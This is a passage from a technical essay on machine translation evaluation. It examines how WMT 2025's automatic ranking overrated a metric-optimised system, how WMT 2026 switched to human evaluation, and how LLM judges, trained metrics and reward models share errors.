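| GEMBA-ESA with Command A | 67.7 | 21.3 | 76.3 → 0.40 | 79.5 → 0.55 |
| GEMBA-ESA with GPT-4.1 | 64.1 | 28.4 | 75.0 → 0.38 | 84.5 → 0.72 |
| Average z | | | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The weakest system, Mistral-7B, had an average of −1.68. Gemini's AutoRank is therefore

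1 + 36 × (0.62 − 0.32) / (0.62 + 1.68) = 5.7

The organisers published 5.6, and the small difference probably comes from rounding in their table.

All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher than Gemini, while both judges scored it lower. Gemini was joint 18th on CometKiwi, 13th on xCOMET and 9th on MetricX, but second with the Command A judge and first with the GPT-4.1 judge. Either judge alone would have ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT seventh.

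Adding the LLM judges moved Gemini up from 15th, where the trained metrics alone would have put it. But the judges had only 40% of the weight, and they would have needed about 73% for Gemini to overtake Shy-hunyuan-MT. Weighting LLM judges, reference-based metrics and QE equally would not have changed the winner either, because the trained metrics would still have had two thirds of the weight.

Tencent trained Shy-hunyuan-MT using XCOMET-XXL as a reward, which may have inflated the system's scores on xCOMET-XL, a smaller related metric. In Egyptian Arabic, the system led the runner-up by 0.26 on xCOMET and 0.07 on MetricX, measured on a common scale, and tied for first on CometKiwi. This is only one language pair, though, and a system can lead on a metric for other reasons.

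### Which scores were closer to the human ones?

In the findings of the 2025 task, Kocmi and colleagues report that Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on the automatic metrics in all but one language pair, but that its performance in the human evaluation was "considerably lower than that of the top-rated systems". Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated. Unless Egyptian Arabic was one of the other two, the judges were right to rank Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT there, and the trained metrics were wrong to rank it below. Across the whole competition, the judges' preference for Gemini was clearly closer to the annotators' preferences than the trained metrics' rankings were.

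*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence against the trained metrics. It uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET with the 2025 human rankings of 37 systems in seven language pairs. MetricX reached 0.29, CometKiwi 0.17 and xCOMET 0.12. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.12 means that xCOMET put 56% of pairs of systems in the same order as people did, compared with 50% by chance. Kanojia and colleagues ran the metrics without references, whereas AutoRank gave references to MetricX and xCOMET, so AutoRank's versions may have done somewhat better.

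Another system from 2025, Laniqo, shows how the average could hide a disagreement between metrics. In English to Czech, it had the second-best xCOMET score, but at least 29 systems scored higher with the GPT-4.1 judge. Its AutoRank was 8.6, slightly better than the 8.8 of Anthropic's Claude 4. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored English-to-Japanese output from nine WMT25 systems, including these two, along with a human translation. Laniqo came last in all four versions of the test. When the translators saw three outputs at a time, it scored 64.5, compared with 78.9 for Claude 4. This suggests that the LLM judges were right about the Czech output, but doesn't prove it, because a system can be much better in Czech than in Japanese.

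Shy-hunyuan-MT's high automatic scores partly reflected how good it was for a small system. It has only seven billion parameters and competed in the constrained category, for systems with at most 20 billion parameters and openly released weights. Human annotators put it in the winning group of that category in ten language pairs, more than any other constrained system. But its scores were also inflated, and AutoRank wrongly placed it above much larger models that people preferred.

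### The language pair that Shy-hunyuan-MT did not win

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri, which the organisers ranked by chrF++ alone. Gemini came first with 40.6, and Shy-hunyuan-MT was 21st of 35 systems with 28.8.

The organisers used chrF++, which few teams optimise, as the only metric for both Bhojpuri and Maasai. Shy-hunyuan-MT must have come first in Maasai, since Bhojpuri was the only language in which it did not. Its poor result in Bhojpuri therefore does not show that changing the metric removed the inflation, and needs some other explanation, such as weak training data for that language.

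chrF++ gave top place in Bhojpuri to the system that won the human evaluation in nearly every other language pair. However, the organisers warned that chrF++ has repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgement, and they chose it because they had nothing better.

### What the automatic scores decided

The organisers called the 2025 automatic ranking preliminary. They released it mainly to help teams write their system descriptions, and said the human results would replace it. Even so, AutoRank affected the official results in two ways.

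The organisers used AutoRank to choose which systems people would evaluate. The budget covered about 18 systems per language pair. They took the eight constrained systems with the best AutoRank and filled the remaining places with the best of the rest. An inflated score could therefore get one system evaluated in place of another. In Egyptian Arabic, for example, the constrained system SRPOL was selected with an AutoRank of 7.9 and the online translator ONLINE-W was left out with 9.0, although both judges scored ONLINE-W higher.

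AutoRank was also the official result for every system that people did not evaluate. These included all the systems in the multilingual subtrack, which covered 15 language pairs such as English to German and English to Hindi. Shy-hunyuan-MT's first places there remain official, although the human evaluation of other pairs gives good reason to doubt them.

### GEMBA-ESA as a training target

The organisers noted that some participants had used GEMBA-ESA "directly as a reward model". This broke no rules, since the prompt was public and the organisers had not held it out.

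Cohere's entry for 2026 shows how thoroughly a team can build a system around this kind of judge. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, describe the process. The lead author also organises the WMT translation task, which the paper discloses. The team generated translations with several expert models and kept them as training data only if they scored above 70 on GEMBA-ESA. When one model corrected another's translation, the pair became training data only if the correction raised the GEMBA-ESA score. An LLM judge then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, and the team tracked progress with GEMBA-ESA on the WMT25 test set:

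| After this training step | GEMBA-ESA score |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 71.3 |
| Fine-tuning on selected translations | 76.2 |
| Preference training | 80.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with an LLM judge | 80.0 |
| A light second round of preference training | 81.8 |

The reinforcement learning improved accuracy but did not raise the average, and it made translations worse for a few low-resource languages. The team attributes that decline to the judge's weakness in those languages, and its last step was mainly meant to repair them. The team did not use reranking or MBR decoding.

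The same paper reports xCOMET scores, which rank the systems differently from GEMBA. On GEMBA, the new model scored 83.6 on the WMT26 test set, 7.1 points above Command A+, Cohere's general model built on the same foundation. On xCOMET, it scored 80.6 on an older test set, 0.4 points below Command A+. Google Translate was 15.4 points behind the new model on GEMBA but 0.2 points ahead of it on xCOMET.

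This looks like the reverse of what happened with Shy-hunyuan-MT, because here a judge's scores rose while a trained metric's stayed flat. The model may have learned what GEMBA rewards. It may equally have made a real improvement that xCOMET did not detect, especially since the WMT26 texts included instructions about style and terminology that xCOMET is not designed to check. The difference in test sets adds to the uncertainty. Human ratings of the new model and Command A+ on the same texts would show which explanation is right.

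If WMT had held out GEMBA-ESA in 2026, it would have had to disqualify this system or decide that filtering does not count as use. The organisers avoided the problem by not ranking systems automatically.

### People score the systems in 2026

WMT (2026) announced in its rules for that year that it would publish no preliminary automatic ranking and would no longer use automatic scores to drop weak systems before the human evaluation. People would evaluate every team's primary submission, except for broken outliers. The organisers could also remove the worst unconstrained systems if the number of submissions was extremely high.

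The human evaluation went ahead on a large scale. The data that WMT released afterwards, which Kanojia and colleagues analysed, contains 23 annotation campaigns, matching the 23 language pairs, with 102,060 scored items from 48 systems. Annotators marked 561,481 errors, about half of them major. In the 16 language pairs they studied, none of the 383 annotators contributed more than 3.8% of the annotations. The previous year, nearly half of the language pairs had no human evaluation.

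Two changes made this affordable. One was dynamic sampling, which WMT described as sampling weaker systems "less and less". *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026), which several WMT organisers co-wrote, explains how such sampling can work.

In one version, annotators first score every system on a small set of passages. The method then repeatedly picks a system at random, and an annotator scores its next passage. A system's chance of being picked is proportional to 1 divided by its current rank, which can change as scores come in. With 40 systems, the current leader gets about 23% of the new annotations, the tenth-placed system 2.3% and the last 0.6%, compared with 2.5% each under an equal division. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, these chances are the best ones for organisers who weight each rank by 1 divided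 by its square, and so care mostly about the top. In simulations on earlier WMT data, the method ranked the leading systems more accurately than an equal division of the same budget did.

Because systems then have scores for different passages, one could look worse just because its passages were harder. The paper deals with this by assuming that

score = system quality + passage difficulty + noise

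It estimates the first two terms from the scores collected so far, uses them to fill in the missing scores, and compares the systems on the full set.

Under a scheme like this, a system cannot keep the annotators' attention with an inflated automatic score, and they may turn to other systems after scoring a few of its translations. The disadvantage is that the lower part of the ranking rests on few annotations, so the team in 35th place learns little about whether it really beat the team in 36th.

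The other change was contrastive annotation, in which annotators see several translations of the same document side by side. In the Japanese trial described earlier, showing three at once cut the average time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation also fell, from 20 points to 17.

At 53.7 seconds each, the 102,060 items in the 2026 evaluation would have taken about 1,500 hours, compared with 2,200 hours if annotators had seen one translation at a time. The true figure could be quite different, because an item at WMT26 could be anything from a short piece of software text to a whole spoken passage. Split among 383 annotators, 1,500 hours is about four hours each, which is a lot to organise but feasible for a competition with industrial sponsors.

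### How systems selected by metrics did with people

In 2026, Kanojia and colleagues entered a system that comes close to a test of metric selection. Ten of their 16 language pairs had no human references, and the team wanted to build substitutes from machine translations. Seven models translated each document under up to five prompts, which gave as many as 26 candidates. The team kept the candidate that MetricX scored best. They had chosen MetricX because it matched the 2025 human rankings best of the three metrics they tried.

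An early version of the selector, which combined MetricX with CometKiwi, picked a translation in the wrong language about 145 times out of 3,277. In English to Kazakh, 54 of its 198 choices were not in Kazakh, including 51 in Russian. The team fixed this by subtracting points from any candidate that a language-identification program identified as being in another language, and submitted the corrected version.

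Human annotators gave that version an average of 75.8 out of 100, which put it 13th of 44 systems. The average hides a sharp split:

| Origin of the translations MetricX picked | Passages | Selected translations | Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,912 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| One of five smaller open models | 2,541 | 65.2 | 82.5 |

The translations MetricX picked from the two large commercial models were nearly as good as those from the strongest systems in the competition, but the ones it picked from smaller models were about 17 points worse than Gemini's. Gemini did equally well on both groups of passages, so the passages where MetricX picked a smaller model's translation were not harder to translate.

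The team had a Gemini translation among its candidates for nearly every document. Submitting those would probably have scored around 82 or 83, about seven points more than the team got by using MetricX to choose among up to 26 candidates. Kanojia and colleagues estimate more cautiously that keeping a large commercial model's translation every time would have raised the score on these passages from 75.9 to 81.3.

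Wu and colleagues at Amsterdam, who used a Gemini judge to select their output, did better. Kanojia and colleagues list the Amsterdam entry among the six strongest in the human evaluation. It scored between 1.5 and 3 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on the passages in the table above. The judge chose only among translations by two strong models, so even a random choice would have been good, and the result does not show that an LLM judge is a safer selector than MetricX. Separating the judge's contribution from that of the models would require human scores for the 2026 translations the judge rejected.

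The organisers also had to make choices in the human evaluation that affect the ranking. Averaging the scores within each document before averaging across documents moves the system selected by MetricX from 13th to 20th place and human-corrected machine translation from eighth to second. The ranking changes because spoken passages make up 20% of the scored items but 66% of the documents, and the translations selected by MetricX were worst on them. Each spoken passage counted as one document, whereas a software document could contain up to 37 scored items. It is unclear from the released data which average the official score uses.

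### Would the old metrics have worked in 2026?

The 2026 metrics task gives an idea of how the metrics behind AutoRank would have performed. *Hy-MT3* reproduces the task's results for eight language pairs, including soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which measures how well a metric's ranking of systems matches the human ranking.

| Metric | SPA |
|---|---|
| Best LLM judges | about 0.92 |
| chrF | 0.890 |
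| COMET-22 | 0.862 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.724 |

These are not quite the versions AutoRank used, but they belong to the same families. The LLM judges were the most accurate, which supports the decision to add them in 2025. More surprisingly, chrF ranked the systems more accurately than any of the three trained metrics. It had done far worse than they did on Tower-v2 in 2024, but that comparison involved a single optimised system, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

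Metric interference could explain the reversal. If many teams in 2026 used metrics related to COMET to filter data, train systems or rerank translations, those metrics would have overrated their systems to different degrees, while chrF would not have. But the 2026 texts also included web pages and software strings, and systems had to follow instructions about format and vocabulary. chrF may have had an advantage because it compares translations with a reference that followed those instructions, while CometKiwi, which came last, doesn't use a reference. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether the trained metrics still did worse among systems whose developers had never used one.

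### Where automatic scores remain

Some competitions at WMT26, such as the model compression task, still relied on automatic scores for translation quality. In that task, teams made a translation model smaller or more efficient. Gowda (2026) reports that the task took its languages, test data and automatic evaluation of translation quality from the main translation task. Teams all compressed Google's Gemma 3 12B in the constrained track, and could start from any model under 20 billion parameters in the unconstrained track.

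Interference is less of a threat in the constrained track, because every team starts from the same weights and shares any tendencies that come from them. In the unconstrained track, teams can build on a model whose developer used a metric as a reward in training, and the organisers could not detect the effects without human evaluation.

The organisers no longer publish an automatic ranking for the main task's test set, but such rankings have also reappeared in developers' papers. Tencent reports results on WMT26 texts using two LLM judges, and Cohere does so using GEMBA. Readers who want to compare new models will mostly find automatic scores.

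Even a lexical metric can become an interfered one when the references are machine-made. Kanojia and colleagues ranked the 2026 systems by chrF against their substitute references. On passages that also had a human translation, this ranking agreed with the human scores as well as a chrF ranking against the human translation did (τ of 0.83 and 0.82, respectively). But GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the substitute references, had the highest chrF score of all systems and came eighth in the annotators' scores.

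## Do different kinds of judge make different errors?

Any metric that used the same machine-made references could have favoured GPT-5.5, as chrF probably did. Metrics can also share errors because they learned from the same human ratings, are built on the same pretrained model, or give higher scores to the same style of writing.

### The same ratings and the same base models

Only one of COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 uses a reference, but their developers trained both on the same data, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. The data consists of human ratings from the WMT tasks of 2017 to 2019 and a second collection called MLQE-PE. If one metric is used for development and the other for evaluation, they may therefore still share biases learned from the same annotators.

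Metrics also share base models. Six of the nine baseline metrics in that task use a neural network, and five of those six are built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. One of the five is BERTScore, which compares the words of a translation and a reference by their numerical representations inside the network. BERTScore was not trained on human ratings, so it shares no ratings with COMET-22, but both use XLM-RoBERTa. Newer metrics use newer base models but are no more varied. MetricX-25, Nvidia's SEGALE-QE and the Amsterdam team's metric all use Gemma 3 12B.

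Shared ratings can be hard to spot, even for specialists. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings of image captions, Polaris, Nebula and Spica. Each has a training set and a test set, and developers have used them to train different metrics. The researchers matched images by their pixels and captions by their text, and found 68.4% of the Polaris test ratings in the Spica training set and 50.2% in the Nebula training set. For Spica, the overlap is only 32% of captions, because the duplicated captions are the ones that several people rated. For 96.7% of those duplicated captions, the average rating was identical in both places.

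To test whether the duplicates matter, Zhang and colleagues retrained the metrics without them. The duplicates had made Pearl, a metric trained on Spica, more accurate only on the duplicated ratings themselves, and the gain grew with every pass through the training data, which points to memorisation. DENEB, trained on Nebula, had gained less than one point. The published comparisons of each metric on its own test set were sound, because hardly any duplicates occur within a collection. But organisers who tested Pearl on Polaris, assuming that a separate collection is independent, would have overestimated its accuracy.

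The same study suggests that a learned metric's accuracy depends heavily on the pretrained network it is built on. A linear regression on the unchanged output of a pretrained network predicted human ratings at least as well as Pearl, DENEB and a third learned metric on all three recent test sets. If most of a metric's accuracy comes from the pretrained network, some of its errors probably do too.

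### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Different kinds of judge can make different errors. In the 2025 translation task, the trained metrics wrongly ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, but the LLM judges did not. It is less clear how much a second LLM adds to the first, because their agreement can have different causes that look the same. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that two models may agree because each reached the answer by reasoning, because both were trained on the test, or because related training data gave them the same tendencies.

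*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the question. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions from a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

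Models from the same developer agreed on more errors, but so did accurate models from different developers. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong, while sharing a developer added only about two percentage points. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer or an architecture mattered more than accuracy did.

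Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. Suppose that 4% of four-option questions have the wrong option marked as correct, and that two models otherwise err independently and at random. If each model truly answers 60% of questions correctly, they will give the same answer on 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each answers 90% correctly, that figure rises to 76%, because on most of those questions both models chose the right answer and the key is wrong. A few bad questions could therefore make accurate models look much more alike than they are. They would not explain why models from the same developer agree more than others of equal accuracy.

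A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But a forecasting error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without any common bias.

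Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested directly whether a judge favours models that resemble it. They measure resemblance with a score called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer, calculated from the probability each model assigns to each option and averaged over all questions. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. For example, if two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly, they should both be right on 49% and choose the same wrong answer on another 3%, for an expected agreement of 52%. If their observed agreement is 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Unlike a plain correlation of errors, κ counts two different wrong answers as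 a disagreement.

Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the answer key. The researchers measured how closely each model resembled each judge by calculating κ from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them more, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, and it tended to be lower for the larger judges. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice versions. A held-out LLM judge can therefore favour some teams even if nobody has optimised their system for that judge.

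Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that κ rose with accuracy, even among models from different developers. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an exception. Across 62 tasks, the deviations of most models tested correlated at about 0.90, but those of Claude and Gemini, the two most accurate models, correlated at only 0.12. With so few tasks, the true figure could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.36, still far below 0.90.

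### Adding more judges

These studies mostly used exam questions, which have one right answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested judges on a task closer to translation evaluation, rating essays, chatbot replies and dialogues on stated criteria. It compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer but write no reasoning.

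The judges made similar errors despite their different designs. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. On all seven datasets with graded ratings, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human ratings.

Some of these apparent errors may be differences of convention. Jev and the LLM judges gave lower ratings on average than people did on six of the seven sets. Human raters also disagreed among themselves. On one set of dialogue turns, an individual rater matched the other raters no better than the judges matched the human ratings. The judges clearly share a standard that differs from the raters', but the results don't show that it is always worse.

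Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used material with much better human labels. Each of 1,000 pairs of sentences had labels from 100 people, who had decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Nine LLMs from seven families did the same task. Kohli calculated the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the panel:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

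where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, n is 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise n above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items. The calculation of effective votes gave 5.79 for human annotators. That comparison favours people, because a mistake made by most annotators would have counted as the correct answer, but the difference is large.

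Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim:

F = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. If each judge accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 only reduces this overlap to 8.2%.

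Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models. They trained small classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

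They also describe a way to find some shared errors without human labels, which is to give each judge two contradictory claims separately. At least one of the claims must be false, so two judges that accept both share an error. In translation, the claims could be "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Organisers could then detect two judges that both favour whichever translation comes first, but not two that both favour formal wording, because those judges would choose the formal translation in either order. In the experiments with text answers, the method found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset.

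### When a judge scores its own student

A system can also resemble a judge because its developers trained it on the judge's output. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the model that wrote a system's training data, or a related model, later judges that system.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, on each set of answers. These "students" competed in pairs, with each of the three large models as the judge. If W(i, j) is the percentage of comparisons that student i wins when judge j decides, the bias towards student i is

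(W(i, i) − A) / A, where A = (W(i, i) + W(i, j)) / 2

To calculate the preference leakage score, take how far each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its mean win rate under the two judges, as a percentage of that mean. The score is the average of this percentage for the two students. Suppose that GPT-4o's and Gemini's students each win 60% of comparisons when their own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other teacher is. Each student's mean win rate is then 50%, and the score is 20%.

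The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%, averaged over two sets of test questions. If the students were evenly matched overall, each would win about 24 percentage points more often with its own teacher as the judge. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama.

The score measures only differences between two judges, so that last result could mean either that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased or that they have the same bias. Each differs strongly from Gemini and hardly at all from the other, which suggests that they share preferences. Organisers who replaced one with the other would probably still get many of the same errors.

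Bias fell as the relation between teacher and judge became more distant:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company, same series of models | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

The last figure may be low partly because the older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were weaker, and a judge that chose at random would have no preference leakage.

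The score also depended on the training method, and was 5.2% when the judges only chose the better of two answers for preference training. Judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers when prompted to, so organisers can't detect the problem by prompting them. But a small classifier correctly identified which teacher's student had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students' answers clearly had recognisable traits picked up in training.

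Style seems to be a large part of it. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Rewriting the format instead reduced it to 9.8%. Any rewriting model also adds its own style, so the test does not cleanly separate the effects of style and format.

These experiments had no human ratings, but a further test used comparisons that people had already decided. GPT-4 wrongly chose the answer of a model trained on GPT output 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly chose the other answer. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

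A held-out Gemini judge might therefore favour a system trained on Gemini's translations, even if the team had never used Gemini as a judge.

### What happened with reward models

Developers of language models ran into the problem of shared error with reward models, which are scorers trained on human choices between pairs of answers. Developers use them for reranking and reinforcement learning, much as translation teams use QE metrics.

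*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes an early experiment with what amounts to a held-out metric. The researchers used one reward model, the gold model, in place of human judges, and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the gold score follows

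R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. The coefficient α sets the initial improvement, and β sets how quickly further optimisation undoes it. The gold score peaks at d = α / 2β. The researchers could predict the height of that peak from the size of the proxy. The proxy's own score follows a curve with a much smaller β, so a developer who looked only at that score would not notice the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model.

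The gold model was a perfect held-out metric because the experiment defined quality as the gold model's score. The experiment therefore shows how a good held-out metric can reveal overoptimisation, but not how good real held-out metrics are.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) studied a more realistic case, in which the second scorer is another imperfect reward model. It found that optimising for one reward model could fail to raise the score from another trained on the same data. Even metrics trained on the same data therefore don't share all their errors, and a held-out metric that differed only in its random starting values could expose some overoptimisation.

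The researchers then combined several reward models into an ensemble. An ensemble whose models differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning did better than a single model, and one whose models were also pretrained separately did better still. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated the problem, because all of its models made some of the same mistakes.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out and optimising for the ensemble approaches optimising for the members' average score. The system therefore learns any bias that remains in that average because the members share it. Kohli's panels of LLM judges reached the same limit, since nine judges were worth little more than two.

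For translation, this suggests that organisers could improve on a held-out copy of a public metric by training a new metric on a different pretrained network. That would remove some of the old network's errors, but errors from the ratings would remain unless the organisers also collected new ratings.

### Does an unrelated metric have to be a poor one?

A metric with few shared errors is of little use if it makes too many errors of its own. For single passages, the 2026 metrics task correlated the difference in a metric's scores for two translations with the difference in the human scores. The following table sets these results, which *Hy-MT3* reproduces, beside the SPA for whole systems:

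| Metric | Type | Single passages | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge, no reference | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Lexical | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU, a version of BLEU | Lexical | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Trained on ratings | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| BERTScore | Neural, not trained on ratings | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Trained on ratings, no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 |

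The LLM judge leads in both columns, and by much more on single passages.

Results for single passages were quite different the year before, in 2025, when chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 (a metric similar to BERTScore) ranked above both the LLM judges and the trained metrics. The organisers called this surprising and could not fully explain it. One possible reason is that they had annotators score only the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most according to chrF. This may have made the differences measured by chrF larger.

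In 2026, COMET-22 was more accurate than chrF on single passages but less accurate on whole systems. This would be expected if chrF made more random errors and COMET-22 made more systematic ones, which remain after averaging over a test set. But the difference on single passages is tiny, and accuracy is measured differently for passages and for systems.

The distinction affects which metric organisers should hold out. Suppose System A is really one point better than System B, but B's developers optimised a metric that shares a bias with the held-out one, so the held-out metric gives B two extra points. On that metric, the difference between the systems' scores has a standard deviation of 10 points across passages. A cruder metric does not have this bias, but its standard deviation is 20 points. Over 1,000 passages, the cruder metric will rank A first 94% of the time, while the more precise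 one will rank B first more than 99% of the time. Over 50 passages, the cruder metric will rank A first only 64% of the time.

chrF differs from this ideal crude metric because some of its errors are systematic. It penalises free wording however many passages organisers average over. In 2024 it ranked the COMET-optimised Tower-v2 much less accurately than the learned metrics did, so its good result in 2026 does not make it a safe final judge.

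For individual decisions, such as whether to flag a bad translation, averaging doesn't help. The formula from Gorbett and colleagues shows how much accuracy matters. If a development metric and a held-out metric each accept 20% of bad translations, with an error correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of bad translations will get past both. Replacing the held-out metric with one that has independent errors but accepts 45% of bad translations reduces this only to 9.0%. The new metric would also accept many more of the bad translations that the development metric catches.

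The severity of the trade-off depends on which metrics teams have optimised. If they have used COMET or MetricX, organisers can hold out a strong LLM judge, which is more accurate and a different kind of scorer. If teams have used strong LLM judges, as Cohere and the Amsterdam team did in 2026, no other kind of metric in the table is nearly as accurate on single passages. Organisers would have to choose between another LLM judge, which probably shares some errors with the ones teams used, and a less accurate metric.

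### Test suites and practical tasks

A test suite checks how well systems handle a particular difficulty, such as pronouns, negation or specialist terms, rather than giving each translation an overall score. It consists of texts written for that purpose and a method for evaluating their translations. WMT26 (2026) invited researchers to submit suites for the eighth year in a row. The organisers mix these texts with the ordinary test texts, collect every system's output and send the translations to the suite's creators to evaluate. WMT argues that suites reveal serious mistakes that good average scores can hide.

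A test suite can avoid some shared errors because it tests something narrower. If an English text makes clear that "the doctor" is a woman, a simple program can check whether the German translation uses "Ärztin" rather than "Arzt". The result doesn't depend on how elegant the rest of the sentence is. But a fixed list of acceptable words can reject a good translation that its designers did not expect, and chrF makes much the same mistake with free wording. A suite also tests only what its designers thought of, so organisers need many suites before they can rank systems by overall quality.

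From 2026, researchers may use LLMs to write and score their suites, as long as they explain how and avoid introducing bias. This makes suites easier to build but could reintroduce the errors of LLM judges. A suite written and scored by Gemini might miss the mistakes that a system learned from Gemini's translations.

Organisers could also test whether a translation conveys the information in the source text. They would write questions about the source and give them to someone who sees only the translation. The score would be the share of correct answers, which would fall if the translation changed a date or left out a condition, but not if the wording were slightly informal. Using an LLM to answer the questions would be cheaper, but it might use general knowledge to guess answers that are missing from the translation. Organisers would have to compare its answers with those it gives without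 any translation.

They could also measure success in a later task, such as whether people can install a device by following translated instructions. This test is closer to the purpose of the instructions, and it would be hard for a system to raise its score through style alone. However, the test would be slow, and many translations could pass even if some read much better than others. It would also be a poor test of a novel, where style is part of what the translator has to convey.

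The evidence that these measures share fewer errors with ordinary metrics is indirect. Li and colleagues found the least preference leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematical ones, and more on writing and programming. Judgements of completeness were also less biased than judgements of fairness. This suggests that checking facts in a translation is less affected by shared preferences than rating its general quality. But models can still share errors when questions have a definite answer, since the models Kim and colleagues studied often chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions.

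## Does the same problem appear outside machine translation?

Search researchers, cell biologists, developers of language models and engineers who clean up noisy recordings all optimise systems for measures that they also use to evaluate them. They have also tested these systems on measures they did not optimise for, ranging from a newer version of the same metric to a panel of listeners. Their results help to show how different a held-out measure has to be from the optimised one.

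### Speech that scores well and sounds terrible

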